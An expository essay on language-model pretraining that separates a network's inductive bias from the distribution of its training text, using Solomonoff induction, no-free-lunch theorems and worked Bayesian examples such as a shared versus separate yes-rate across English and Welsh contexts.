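# A learner's inductive bias and the distribution of its training data: two priors in language-model pretraining

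## Background: learning to predict text, and universal induction

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous sample of it. Some researchers describe such a model as an approximation to universal induction, an ideal method of prediction that averages over all computer programs. Others say that it has a human-data prior, meaning that its starting expectations match the human writing in the sample. It is unclear whether the two groups disagree. Wyeth (2025), in *LLM in-context learning as approximating Solomonoff*, pointed out that universal induction and language models are optimal for different distributions of strings. Wyeth allowed that internet text might arguably be a special case of the universal distribution, but found that view somewhat forced.

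### Next-token prediction and log loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens:

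$$p(x_{1:n}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before position $t$.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the log loss. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and 10 bits for 1/1024. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Genewein, Grau-Moya, Wenliang and colleagues (2026) recall in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, can turn any predictor into a lossless compressor whose output is about as long as the predictor's log loss. Lowering the loss on a text is therefore equivalent to compressing it better.

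Suppose that after "the cat sat on the" the source of the training text continues with "mat" half the time, and with "sofa" and "roof" a quarter of the time each. A model with exactly these probabilities has a loss of 1 bit when the next word is "mat" and 2 bits otherwise, an average of 1.5 bits. A model that swaps the probabilities of "mat" and "sofa" has an average loss of 1.75 bits. A model that is certain of "mat" has zero loss until a different word appears, at which point its loss is infinite.

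No choice of probabilities does better than 1.5 bits here. Write $\mu$ for the source's probabilities and $\rho$ for the model's. The average loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a \mu(a)\log_2 \rho(a) = -\sum_a \mu(a)\log_2 \mu(a) + \sum_a \mu(a)\log_2 \frac{\mu(a)}{\rho(a)}.$$

The first part, the entropy, depends only on the source. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, because $\ln z \le z-1$ gives $\sum \mu \ln(\rho/\mu) \le \sum(\rho-\mu) \le 0$, with equality only when $\rho$ and $\mu$ agree on every token. In the example, this divergence is the swapped model's extra quarter of a bit. The argument applies separately in every context the source produces. Contexts the source never produces add nothing to the average, so the loss does not constrain the model's predictions there.

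### Hypotheses, priors and inductive bias

A reader opens an unsigned document and wants to predict its spelling. There are two hypotheses: the writer spells in the British way or in the American way. Before reading, the reader gives them probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, which are the prior. Suppose that a British speller writes "-our" in words like "colour" with probability 0.9 and an American speller with probability 0.1. Once the reader meets "colour", these two numbers are the likelihoods, the probability of the evidence on each hypothesis. Bayes' rule combines them:

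$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)},$$

where $h$ is a hypothesis, $D$ the evidence, and $P(D)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. The British hypothesis gets 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and the American one 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. After rescaling, the posterior probability of a British speller is 3/4.

The reader forecasts the next such word by averaging the predictions of both hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. This average is called the predictive distribution. The probability of an "-our" spelling was 0.3 before the first word and is 0.7 after it. A reader who initially gave the British hypothesis a probability of only 1/10 would give it 1/2 after seeing the same word. The same calculation works for a longer list of hypotheses, and the weighted average over the whole list is called a Bayesian mixture.

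A learner cannot get its starting weights from evidence alone. Suppose a learner must sort objects into two classes, and it starts with every possible sorting and discards those that conflict with its training examples. For any object outside the examples, exactly half of the remaining sortings put it in the first class, because each one can be paired with another that differs only on that object. The examples therefore give the learner no reason to choose either class. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell (1997) defined a learner's inductive bias as any minimal set of assertions that, together with the training examples, makes its answers on new cases follow deductively. Gordon and desJardins quote a looser definition from Mitchell's work in 1980, in which bias is anything, other than consistency with the examples, that leads a learner to choose one generalization over another.

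Mitchell's definition concerns firm answers, and Yudkowsky (2007), in *Inductive Bias*, extends it to probabilities by identifying inductive bias with a prior over whole sequences of observations. In his example, balls are drawn from an urn of ten. One person knows that the urn holds five red balls and five white. Another knows only that somebody picked a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and used it as the chance of red for each ball. Before seeing anything, both give red a probability of 1/2 on every draw. After three red balls are drawn, the first person expects red with probability 2/7, because two of the seven remaining balls are red, and the second with probability 4/5. Priors that agree about each single draw can therefore lead to opposite updates from the same data. A third person, who knows that each ball had an independent 1/4 chance of being red, stays at 1/4 however many draws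 follow.

In *Solomonoff Induction*, a philosophical study of the method, Sterkenburg (2026) takes it as a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm has restrictive biases of this kind, which help in some circumstances and hurt in others. A neural network's biases are implicit in its architecture (how its parts connect), its random initial weights, and its optimizer (the procedure that changes the weights during training). "Inductive bias" without further qualification means the preferences that come from these three rather than from the data.

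### Universal induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that applies whenever some computer program could have produced the data. His construction starts from a reference machine, which is a universal computer: it can imitate any other computer after reading a description of it. The machine reads a program, a string of bits, from left to right, and writes its output from left to right without erasing any of it.

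Now let coin flips supply the program. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so a 10-bit program has roughly one chance in a thousand and a 20-bit program one in a million. The universal mixture $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $U$ is the reference machine and $x*$ is any output that starts with $x$. The sum counts each program only up to the bit at which $x$ is complete, so that no program is counted twice. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* stresses that the coin flips produce the description of a history rather than the history itself, and that a random description tends to yield a history with regularities. If the coin flips produced the data directly, every continuation would be equally likely and the past would be no help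 in predicting it.

Prediction is a matter of division. The probability of the symbol $a$ after the string $x$ is

$$M(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x)}.$$

Suppose, unrealistically, that only two programs have outputs that begin with 010101. One is 5 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 8 bits long and prints 010101 followed by nothing but ones. Then $M(010101)$ is 1/32 + 1/256 = 9/256. The shorter program contributes 8/256 of this, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 8/9. If the next symbol is 0, the longer program is ruled out. On a real reference machine, infinitely many programs contribute to the sum, but the calculation is still Bayes' rule. A program of length $\ell$ has prior $2^{-\ell}$, and its likelihood is one if it reproduces the data and zero otherwise.

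Text does not look like the output of a deterministic program, and $M$ does not require it to be. The first bits of a program can describe a random source, and the later bits can supply the randomness used to sample from it. $M$ is therefore also a Bayesian mixture over all the sources that a computer can simulate using random bits, and sources with short descriptions get large weights. Because some programs stop producing output after finitely many symbols, the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than one.

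If the data come from a computable source, the predictions of $M$ approach the source's probabilities, and the total error stays finite. Changing the reference machine changes $M(x)$ by at most a constant factor, though that constant may be large.

No computer can carry out the method exactly. A computer can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell}$ whenever one of them prints $x$. But some programs run for an extremely long time before they print anything, and no general procedure can tell which of them will eventually print $x$, so the total could still grow at any moment. Prediction is harder still, because the estimate of $M(a \mid x)$ is a ratio of two such totals and can rise or fall as they grow. Sterkenburg gives a proof that no procedure approximates these predictions even from below.

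No computable predictor can eventually learn every computable sequence of zeros and ones, as universal induction does. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, a program can run it at each step and output a symbol to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol. Every language model is a computable predictor, so for each model there are programs with this simple design whose output the model never learns to predict.

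### Base models and in-context learning

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model, and developers train it further to make an assistant. A base model's weights stay fixed during use, but its predictions still adapt to the prompt, the text that the user supplies. This adaptation is called in-context learning.

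In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested language models on coin flips, where Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. They gave small open models 50 variants of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of heads and tails. Every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. The base models stayed at roughly 60–80% heads even when the prompt explicitly stated a different bias. Listing earlier flips in the prompt changed their probabilities much more. Three flips noticeably improved the match to the coin's bias, though even a hundred did not make it exact.

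The Bayesian comparison treats a prior as a number of imaginary flips. With 7 imaginary heads and 3 imaginary tails, the forecast probability of heads starts at 7/10 and falls to 7/20 after ten real tails. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' forecasts closely followed this kind of rule when it gave older flips somewhat less weight than recent ones. Most of the remaining error came from poor starting points rather than faulty updating. They claimed only that the predictions behave in a Bayesian way, not that a model represents hypotheses and weights internally.

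### The two slogans

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, state the first slogan in its strongest form, that training approximates $M$ and next-token prediction approximates prediction with $M$. They build the trained model's weights into the reference machine, so that a program for a text consists mainly of the text's compressed code under the model, plus a random seed for generating what follows. Summing $2^{-\ell}$ over all seeds gives a quantity that never exceeds $M$ for the text and that rises as the log loss falls. Genewein and colleagues more cautiously regard pretrained models as among the most practical approximations to universal induction so far, with a gap that is still large and will never close completely. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff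 Induction Estimators*, reject the slogan. They argue that the next-token objective fits whatever conditional probabilities the data supply and does not weight programs by length, although they accept that a network may learn algorithms during training.

The claim that a language model approximates universal induction can't be tested until "approximates" is defined. Sterkenburg observes that for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and resource limits under which it counts as an approximation to universal induction. So anyone testing the claim has to fix the reference machine and a standard of closeness beforehand. Versions of the claim also differ in what $M$ is conditioned on. In one, the model's probability for the next symbol is close to $M(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt})$. In another, it is close to $M(\text{next} \mid \text{training text}, \text{prompt})$. Wyeth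 leans toward the latter, expecting in-context learning to resemble a universal distribution that already has some background information.

The version without the training text has a measurable consequence. On the output of an $\ell$-bit program, $M$'s total loss is at most $\ell$ bits, however long the output is, because that program alone contributes $2^{-\ell}$ to the sum. If a model approximates $M$ closely, its loss per symbol should also fall close to zero on a long sequence generated by a short program, even when the sequence resembles nothing that people write.

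The second slogan, that a language model has a human-data prior, is about where the model's expectations start. Let $\mu$ now be the text distribution, the probabilities with which strings occur in the source of the training text. The claim is that a base model's probability for a string $x$ is close to $\mu(x)$, so when a prompt leaves open several continuations or several kinds of writer, the model should weight them about as $\mu$ does. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) applies a similar idea to characters, in which pretraining teaches a model a distribution over the personas in its training text, and later training reweights that distribution as evidence would. Zhang, McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, use "prior" for the distribution over token sequences that a model has learned, and blame it for some failures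 at simple deterministic tasks such as counting or forming acronyms.

This claim is also testable. If developers change how often something occurs in the training text, the base model's probabilities should change to match, and its errors should lean towards strings that are common in the text. $\mu$ has no conditional probabilities for a prompt that the source never produces, so the claim alone gives no prediction there.

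## Two meanings of "prior" and how to tell them apart

A base model assigns probabilities to the next token even after a prompt that its training source never produces. Those probabilities depend on the text the model saw and on how the network generalizes from it. People call each of these influences a "prior". In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, David Wolpert (2021) separates them by giving the world one probability distribution and the learner another, which he calls the extended Bayesian framework.

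### One distribution for the world, one for the learner

Let $f$ be the target, the true rule that connects inputs to outputs. $P(f)$ is how often each target actually occurs. The target generates training data $d$ with probability $P(d \mid f)$. The learner uses $d$ to produce a hypothesis $h$, its guess at the target, and $P(h \mid d)$ is the probability of each guess. This framework defines the learning algorithm as $P(h \mid d)$, so two programs that turn the same data into the same guesses count as one learner, even if they work differently inside.

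Write $C(f,h,d)$ for the cost of a guess, such as its share of wrong answers on inputs outside the training data. The expected cost is

$$E(C \mid d) = \sum_{f,h} P(h \mid d)\,P(f \mid d)\,C(f,h,d),$$

where Bayes' rule makes $P(f \mid d)$ proportional to $P(d \mid f)P(f)$. The two probabilities multiply because the learner's only contact with the target is through the data.

Suppose only two possible targets fit the data, they disagree on every remaining input, and the first has probability 0.8. A learner that guesses the first target 90% of the time has an expected error of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. One that guesses the second target 90% of the time has an expected error of 0.74. If the second target had probability 0.8 instead, the first learner's expected error would be 0.74 and the second's would be 0.26.

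Wolpert's 2020 chapter *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* describes this kind of sum as an inner product of two vectors. One contains everything about how the learner operates and the other everything about the world, with no overlap. Performance depends on how well the two are aligned, and they can be aligned for historical reasons. Wolpert's example is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, where thousands of person-years of research have presumably produced algorithms suited to the instances that researchers care about. Engineers have likewise kept the network designs that worked well on text, so a good match between architecture and text is unsurprising, but the two are still separate things.

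In pretraining, the target $f$ is the text distribution, meaning the source's probabilities for the next token in every context. The training text is $d$, and $P(f)$ is a distribution over the sources that the learner might have had to predict.

### No free lunch

The framework's best-known results are the no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert (1996) published in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. A simple version extends the earlier count of ways to sort objects into two classes. Suppose there are $n$ inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and the data fix the outputs of $m$ inputs. Then $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data, and $k^{n-m-1}$ of them give any particular output at a given unseen input, so any guess there is right under exactly $1/k$ of the functions that fit. If these functions are equally probable, the expected error on unseen inputs is $1-1/k$ whatever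 $P(h \mid d)$ is.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the count with functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. The data are $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. Most people would guess that $f(0)=0$, but the remainder when $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ is divided by 19 also fits the data and gives $f(0)=9$. About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible values of $f(0)$.

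Even when a learner is restricted to a small class of functions, its prediction depends on which class is chosen. Only one of the 361 straight lines here fits the three data points, and it predicts 0. Only one of the 361 cubics that begin $x^3-4x^2$ fits them, and it predicts 9. The preference for straight lines must therefore come from something other than the data points.

Learners have the same distribution of errors across all possible histories, as well as the same average. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 methods of predicting from the days before. Each method is right every time in one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one, because each pattern of hits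 and misses for a given method corresponds to exactly one history.

Log loss gives a harsher result. If a learner assigns probabilities $q(y)$ to the $k$ possible outputs at an unseen input, its loss averaged over all the functions that fit is $-\frac{1}{k}\sum_y \log_2 q(y)$. The minimum is $\log_2 k$ bits, reached only by giving every output the same probability, so any definite expectation about unseen inputs makes a learner worse on this average. Language models have definite expectations about text they have never seen, and they predict it far better than chance, so real text must be very unlike a uniform draw from all possibilities.

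Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that the uniform distribution lacks motivation and amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert uses the uniform average as a tool, without claiming that the world is uniform, and he gets a similar theorem by averaging over all possible distributions $P(f)$. A learner that beats another under some of these distributions loses correspondingly under the rest. In his view, saying that the real $P(f)$ is non-uniform doesn't help anyone choose a learner unless they also say which distribution it is.

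Both sides agree that every fixed procedure from data to conclusions has an inductive bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms also take as input a class of hypotheses chosen by the user, and that such an algorithm can be justified relative to that choice. The theorems also apply to universal induction. Wolpert observes that attempts to refute them with algorithmic information theory assume a prior that favours hypotheses with short programs.

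### Why past problems cannot supply the first bias

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count also rules out getting the bias from experience, where a learner sees which assumptions worked on earlier problems and uses them on the next one.

Suppose there are $N$ problems, and the learner has found out the complete function for $m$ of them. There are $k^n$ possible functions, so we can number them. The series of problems is then a function from each problem's position in the series to the number of its function. The earlier argument applies with $N$ in place of $n$ and $k^n$ in place of $k$, so among all the series that fit the learner's experience, every possible function comes next equally often.

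They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. An infinite population of creatures faces one test a day, and each creature's genes make it compute a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. The correct answer is always the input itself, and a creature that gives any other answer dies. If the first generation contains every function equally often, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive tests on 4, 8 and 11 will pass a test on a new number, which is no better than chance. Selection improves later performance if the first generation favours suitable functions. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that this happened in nature, because molecules form simple circuits more readily than complicated ones.

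Choosing a learner by its results has the same problem. In cross-validation, a researcher tests several learning algorithms on held-out data and keeps the best. Wolpert points out that keeping the worst does just as well on average over all possible targets. Almost nobody would do that, so scientists evidently rely on some assumption about the world, though he says nobody has formalized it.

A language model can therefore learn an enormous number of expectations from its training text, but only if the network already has some way of generalizing from that text to new cases.

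### An example with two contexts

Suppose a yes-or-no question can be asked in two contexts. Context A is the question in English, which occurs 1,000 times in the training data and is answered "yes" 700 times. Context B is the same question in Welsh, which never occurs in the training data. One learner assumes that both contexts share a single rate of "yes". Another assumes that each context has its own, unrelated rate. Before seeing the data, both learners treat every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

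After $s$ "yes" answers out of $n$, the posterior density of a rate $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta^s(1-\theta)^{n-s}$. Averaging over this density gives the probability that the next answer is "yes":

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

This formula is Laplace's rule of succession, which *Inductive Bias* uses for its second urn. Here it gives 701/1002, or about 0.70. For a context that has its own rate and no data, it gives 1/2. If the training data had contained 300 "yes" answers instead, the first result would be 301/1002, or about 0.30.

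| | 700 "yes" in A | 300 "yes" in A |
|---|---|---|
| **One shared rate** | A: 0.70, B: 0.70 | A: 0.30, B: 0.30 |
| **Separate rates** | A: 0.70, B: 0.50 | A: 0.30, B: 0.50 |

Changing the data changes the prediction for A by the same amount for both learners. Changing the learner changes the prediction for B but not for A. In the top-left cell, the prediction for B is 0.70. That number comes from the data, but it applies to B only because the learner assumes a shared rate, so it makes no sense to ask what fraction of the prediction is due to the data.

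More data about A would reduce the influence of the starting assumptions in A, but the gap between 0.70 and 0.50 in B would remain even after a million English answers. Both learners give exactly the same probability to the training answers, so their training loss can't be used to tell them apart.

Which learner does better on B depends on $P(f)$. If the true rate in B is also 0.70, the shared-rate learner loses 0.88 bits per answer on average, while the learner with separate rates loses 1 bit. If the true rate in B is 0.30, the shared-rate learner loses 1.37 bits and the other still loses 1. If those are the only two possibilities, the shared-rate learner has the lower average loss only when B's rate matches A's in more than about 76% of cases.

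A uniform prior still reflects a choice of bias, because it can be uniform over a shared rate or over sequences of answers. A uniform prior over the rate gives ten "yes" answers in a row a probability of 1/11, whereas treating every sequence as equally likely gives 1/1024. A learner that is uniform over sequences predicts 0.50 in both contexts whatever the data, because it treats each answer as independent of the others. Wolpert notes that statistical physics has been very successful using a uniform distribution over patterns rather than frequencies.

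### How one word came to cover both

Before any data arrive, both learners give "yes" a probability of 1/2 in each context. They differ on pairs. The shared-rate learner gives a probability of 1/3 to "yes" in both contexts, and the other gives it 1/4. In general, a prior over hypotheses always produces a distribution over strings:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(x \mid h).$$

The text distribution is also a distribution over strings, so a learner's bias and the source of its data are the same kind of mathematical object, and either could be called "a distribution over text". *Inductive Bias* equates inductive bias with a prior over sequences, but this does not imply that the prior resembles the sequences that really occur. In fact, the post says that a learner whose bias favours the wrong sequences may learn slowly, or even in the wrong direction.

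Converting to strings also loses information. A learner whose only hypothesis is a fair coin makes the same predictions as one that gives equal weight to every possible sequence of flips. So a complete list of a model's probabilities for strings would not show which hypotheses, if any, they came from.

Another source of confusion is that Bayesian learning can proceed in stages. If data $d_1$ arrive first and $d_2$ later, and each hypothesis treats them as independent, then

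$$P(h \mid d_1, d_2) \propto P(d_2 \mid h)\,P(h \mid d_1).$$

The posterior from the first stage is the prior for the second. After the 1,000 English answers, the shared-rate learner behaves as if it had started with 701 imaginary "yes" answers and 301 imaginary "no" answers. Ten Welsh answers, all "no", lower its probability of "yes" for the next Welsh answer only to 0.69, whereas the learner with separate rates would drop to 0.08. At this point, one could reasonably say that the shared-rate learner has a strong prior towards "yes", although it started with no preference between the two answers.

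Some people reach for a stricter usage. One commenter on *Inductive Bias* insists that priors over sequences never update, because they define in advance how the learner will respond to every possible history. In this usage, a learner has only one prior, and its later expectations are its current beliefs. This is tidy but hard to apply to a language model, because developers and users usually begin with a finished base model, so its expectations are their starting point.

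"Inductive bias" has shifted in the same way. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a pretrained model as a learning algorithm that takes a small dataset and returns a function that makes predictions. The model's inductive bias is then the kind of function it tends to return, and this bias includes whatever the model learned in pretraining.

They measure this bias by repeatedly adapting the same model to small artificial datasets, each consistent with some proposed description of the world. In the simplest case, the description sorts inputs into states, and each state has an output of 0 or 1. They then measure how often the model gives the same output to two inputs in the same state, and how often it gives different outputs to inputs in different states. Both measures are needed because a model that always answered 1 would score perfectly on the first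 and zero on the second.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet at each point. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the subset of the data. In the board game Othello, models tended to distinguish positions by their legal next moves rather than by the whole board.

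Newton's laws generated every orbit in the training data, but the model's extrapolations did not follow them. Its learned tendencies were therefore not simply a copy of the process that generated the data. The probe treats the pretrained model as a single unit, so it does not show how much the architecture contributed to those tendencies. In Wolpert's notation, the probe concerns $P(h \mid d_2)$ for a learner already trained on $d_1$, so "learned bias" is a clearer name for what it tests than "inductive bias" alone.

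### What people write and what they believe

The training objective only concerns what people write, so the term "human-data prior" can mislead by suggesting that a model starts with human beliefs. People tend to mention what is unusual and rarely write, for example, that a sheep is white. This tendency is known as reporting bias.

Suppose everyone correctly believes that 95% of sheep are white and 5% are black, but writers mention the colour of only 1% of the white sheep in their stories and 50% of the black ones. For every 10,000 sheep, the text then mentions 95 white ones and 250 black ones, so 72% of the mentions are of black sheep. A model that fits this text perfectly gives "black" a probability of 0.72 once a writer has begun to name a sheep's colour. The model achieves the lowest possible expected log loss on such text, but its probability is far from the 0.05 that everyone believes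 is the proportion of black sheep.

The same model might answer correctly when someone asks what colour most sheep are, because people also write general statements about sheep. Its probabilities in stories and its answers to direct questions come from different contexts. As with the English and Welsh questions, how the model connects contexts determines whether it also uses the general statements to judge how common black sheep are in a new context.

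Text also diverges from belief because novelists describe events they do not believe happened, advertisers exaggerate, and prolific writers and widely copied pages count many times over. A learner can closely match what people write, what they believe or what is true and still miss the other two.

The preference for heads that Gupta and colleagues found may arise because writers mention heads more often than tails, even though people generally believe that coins are fair. The coin forecasts alone are not enough to establish this, because a bias in the network could produce the same preference.

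### What "prior" names at each stage

A language model passes through several stages, and people use the word at all of them.

| Stage | Where its expectations come from | What "prior" usually names |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | Architecture, initial weights and optimizer | The inductive bias: which functions training favours among those that fit the text equally well |
| Base model | All of these, plus the training text | The model's probabilities for strings, and the weights these imply for different kinds of writer |
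| Prompted model | The base model and the prompt, with no change to the weights | The base model's expectations before it received the prompt |
| Further-trained model | The base model and the developers' later training data | The base model's expectations during that training, or the finished model's expectations in use |

An untrained network's first predictions show almost nothing of its inductive bias. A newly initialized language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens typically gives them all roughly equal probability, for a loss of about 15.6 bits per token. The bias shows in how these predictions change during training, just as the two learners in the example gave the same answers until they received data. A statement about what a network "expects" before training is therefore about which updates it will make.

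Ebtekar and colleagues also distinguish the first two stages. For an untrained network, they treat the background information as something like common computing operations. For a pretrained network, it can include the training text or the weights that represent it.

The text distribution plays different roles in pretraining and prompting. Suppose a quarter of the documents in a source use British spelling. During pretraining, that proportion is part of the single target the network has to learn. When the trained model continues a new document, the target is the writer's spelling habit, and the proportion is now $P(f)$, the frequency of writers who use British spelling. A model that starts with a probability of 1/4 that the writer uses British spelling has the right prior for documents from this source. It learned that prior from data, through an inductive bias that let the network treat spelling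 as a habit of the writer.

Some features of the first prior can survive every later stage. Suppose an ideal Bayesian learner initially considers one hypothesis three times as probable as another, and the two make identical predictions about the whole training text. The ratio will still be three to one after training, however long the text is. If the hypotheses disagree only about a prompt that the source never produces, the learner will weight their answers three to one on that prompt. More text from the same source would not change the ratio, but text on which the hypotheses made different predictions would. Gradient-based training of a network is not exact Bayesian updating, so whether real models preserve such ratios is an empirical question.

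## What universal induction predicts after reading human text

Universal induction is an exact Bayesian learner with explicit starting weights, so we can calculate how far a body of text overrides them. Before any data, $M$ does not particularly favor English, so a base model should be compared with $M(\cdot \mid D)$, the probabilities that universal induction gives to new text after processing the training corpus $D$. If the corpus is long enough, these probabilities come close to the text distribution $\mu$ on the kinds of text that $\mu$ often produces. The two slogans are compatible for such text, because universal induction is the learning process and its result is close to a human-data prior.

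### Dominance and the convergence bound

Let $K(\mu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine sample from $\mu$. The coin flips supply this program with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and later flips then make the output begin with $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$. Other programs may print $x$ too, which can only add to the total. So

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x),$$

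$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu).$$

The first line is called dominance. Taking logarithms gives the second line, which means that $M$'s total log loss on any text exceeds $\mu$'s by at most $K(\mu)$ bits.

Suppose the only two programs are the earlier 5-bit one, which prints 01 forever, and the 8-bit one, which prints 010101 and then only ones, and that the 8-bit program generates the data. The first symbol has probability 9/256, which gives a loss of 4.83 bits. The next five symbols add no loss because both programs agree on them. The seventh has probability 1/9 and adds 3.17 bits. The total is exactly 8 bits, the length of the program that generates the data, and later symbols add no loss. Dominance limits the total loss, but a large part of it can still come after a run of perfect predictions.

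Averaging the second line over texts drawn from $\mu$ shows that the expected excess loss, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $M$ from $\mu$, is also at most $K(\mu)$. The proof given by Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, then splits this divergence by position. If $d_t$ is the expected excess loss on token $t$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t \le K(\mu).$$

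No term is negative and the sum is finite even for an endless text, so the expected excess per token must shrink towards zero. For text coded in binary, the same proof shows that the expected squared differences between the two forecasts of the next bit add up to at most $\frac{\ln 2}{2}K(\mu)$, or about $0.35\,K(\mu)$, a theorem Solomonoff published in 1978.

This convergence result assumes that $\mu$ is computable. When Chater and Vitányi apply this assumption to language, the program accounts for grammar and for regularities in what people choose to say, and the coin flips account for chance influences such as the weather. Sentences need not be independent, so the program can link the articles in a journal as well as the words in a sentence. Chater and Vitányi call computability a conjecture that might turn out false but that nobody can verify. Sterkenburg regards it as an inductive assumption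 that is hard to evaluate.

Part of the result holds even without the assumption that human text has a computable source. Sterkenburg proves that a Bayesian mixture's total log loss on any sequence exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most $-\log_2 w$, where $w$ is the predictor's starting weight. If a trained language model's weights and code fit in a one-gigabyte file (8 billion bits), then $M$'s total loss on any text exceeds that model's by at most about 8 billion bits. Without a computable source, there might be no $\mu$ for $M$ to converge to, but $M$ would still match every storable language model in average loss over a long enough text.

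### What the bound guarantees for a real corpus

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a program of 8 billion bits describes the source of human text, and that the corpus has 10 trillion tokens. The average expected excess is then at most

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bits}}{10^{13}\ \text{tokens}} = 0.0008\ \text{bits per token}.$$

That is about 1/300 of the 0.25 bits that swapping the probabilities of "mat" and "sofa" added to the loss in the first section's example. But nobody has measured $K(\mu)$ for human text, and no general procedure can compute it. If it were $10^{15}$ bits, the bound would allow an excess loss of 100 bits per token. An untrained network's total loss is only about 15.6 bits per token, so the bound would be useless.

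Any learner with a small excess loss on this source also makes nearly the same predictions as $\mu$ on common text, whether or not it learned by universal induction. Even if Zenil and colleagues are right that next-token training does not weight programs by length, a trained model's predictions on ordinary prose could still be close to $M(\cdot \mid D)$. Low loss on ordinary text is therefore good evidence for a human-data prior on such text, but very weak evidence that the network learned by anything like universal induction.

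The bound guarantees almost nothing about rare kinds of text. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10 trillion tokens come from letters in a little-written dialect. The bound allows the whole excess of 8 billion bits to fall on these letters, which is 8 million bits per token. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 possible tokens would give a loss of only about 15.6 bits per token, so the bound is consistent with $M$ having learned nothing about the dialect.

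How well $M$ would do depends on how much the dialect adds to the description of everything else. Suppose that leaving out the dialect's rules makes the program for $\mu$ 2,000 bits shorter and changes none of its other predictions. After the rest of the corpus, the shorter program has $2^{2000}$ times the weight of the full one. The full program catches up only when its better predictions have saved 2,000 bits on dialect text, so 1,000 tokens are enough only if it saves an average of at least 2 bits per token. If the dialect is so close to standard English that its rules take only 200 bits, the full program catches up after 100 tokens at the same saving per token. The preference for short programs therefore still strongly affects $M$'s predictions on rare text, even after an enormous corpus.

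### Learning grammar from correct sentences

Chater and Vitányi developed these results to address an older argument about how children learn language. A child who hears "He's taller than she is" might infer that "is" can always be shortened, and accept "He is taller than she's". Adults rarely correct such mistakes, and every correct sentence the child hears is consistent with the rule. Some linguists concluded that children must be born with a restriction on this rule.

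A theorem by E. M. Gold (1967) seemed to support them. Gold proved that if a family of languages contains every finite language and at least one infinite one, no learner can correctly identify every language in the family from every possible sequence of its sentences.

Chater and Vitányi considered an ideal learner that predicts with $M$. Suppose that at some point it gives a total probability $\Delta$ to words that would be ungrammatical there. Only $1-\Delta$ is left for the words that can occur, so the expected excess loss is at least

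$$\log_2\frac{1}{1-\Delta} \ge \frac{\Delta}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,\Delta.$$

The total excess is at most $K(\mu)$ bits, so the expected values of $\Delta$ sum to at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, or $0.69\,K(\mu)$, over an endless text. The bound in the published theorem is $K(\mu)/\ln 2$, about twice as large, but the proof gives the tighter one. With the illustrative numbers above, the learner would give ungrammatical tokens an average probability of less than 0.0006.

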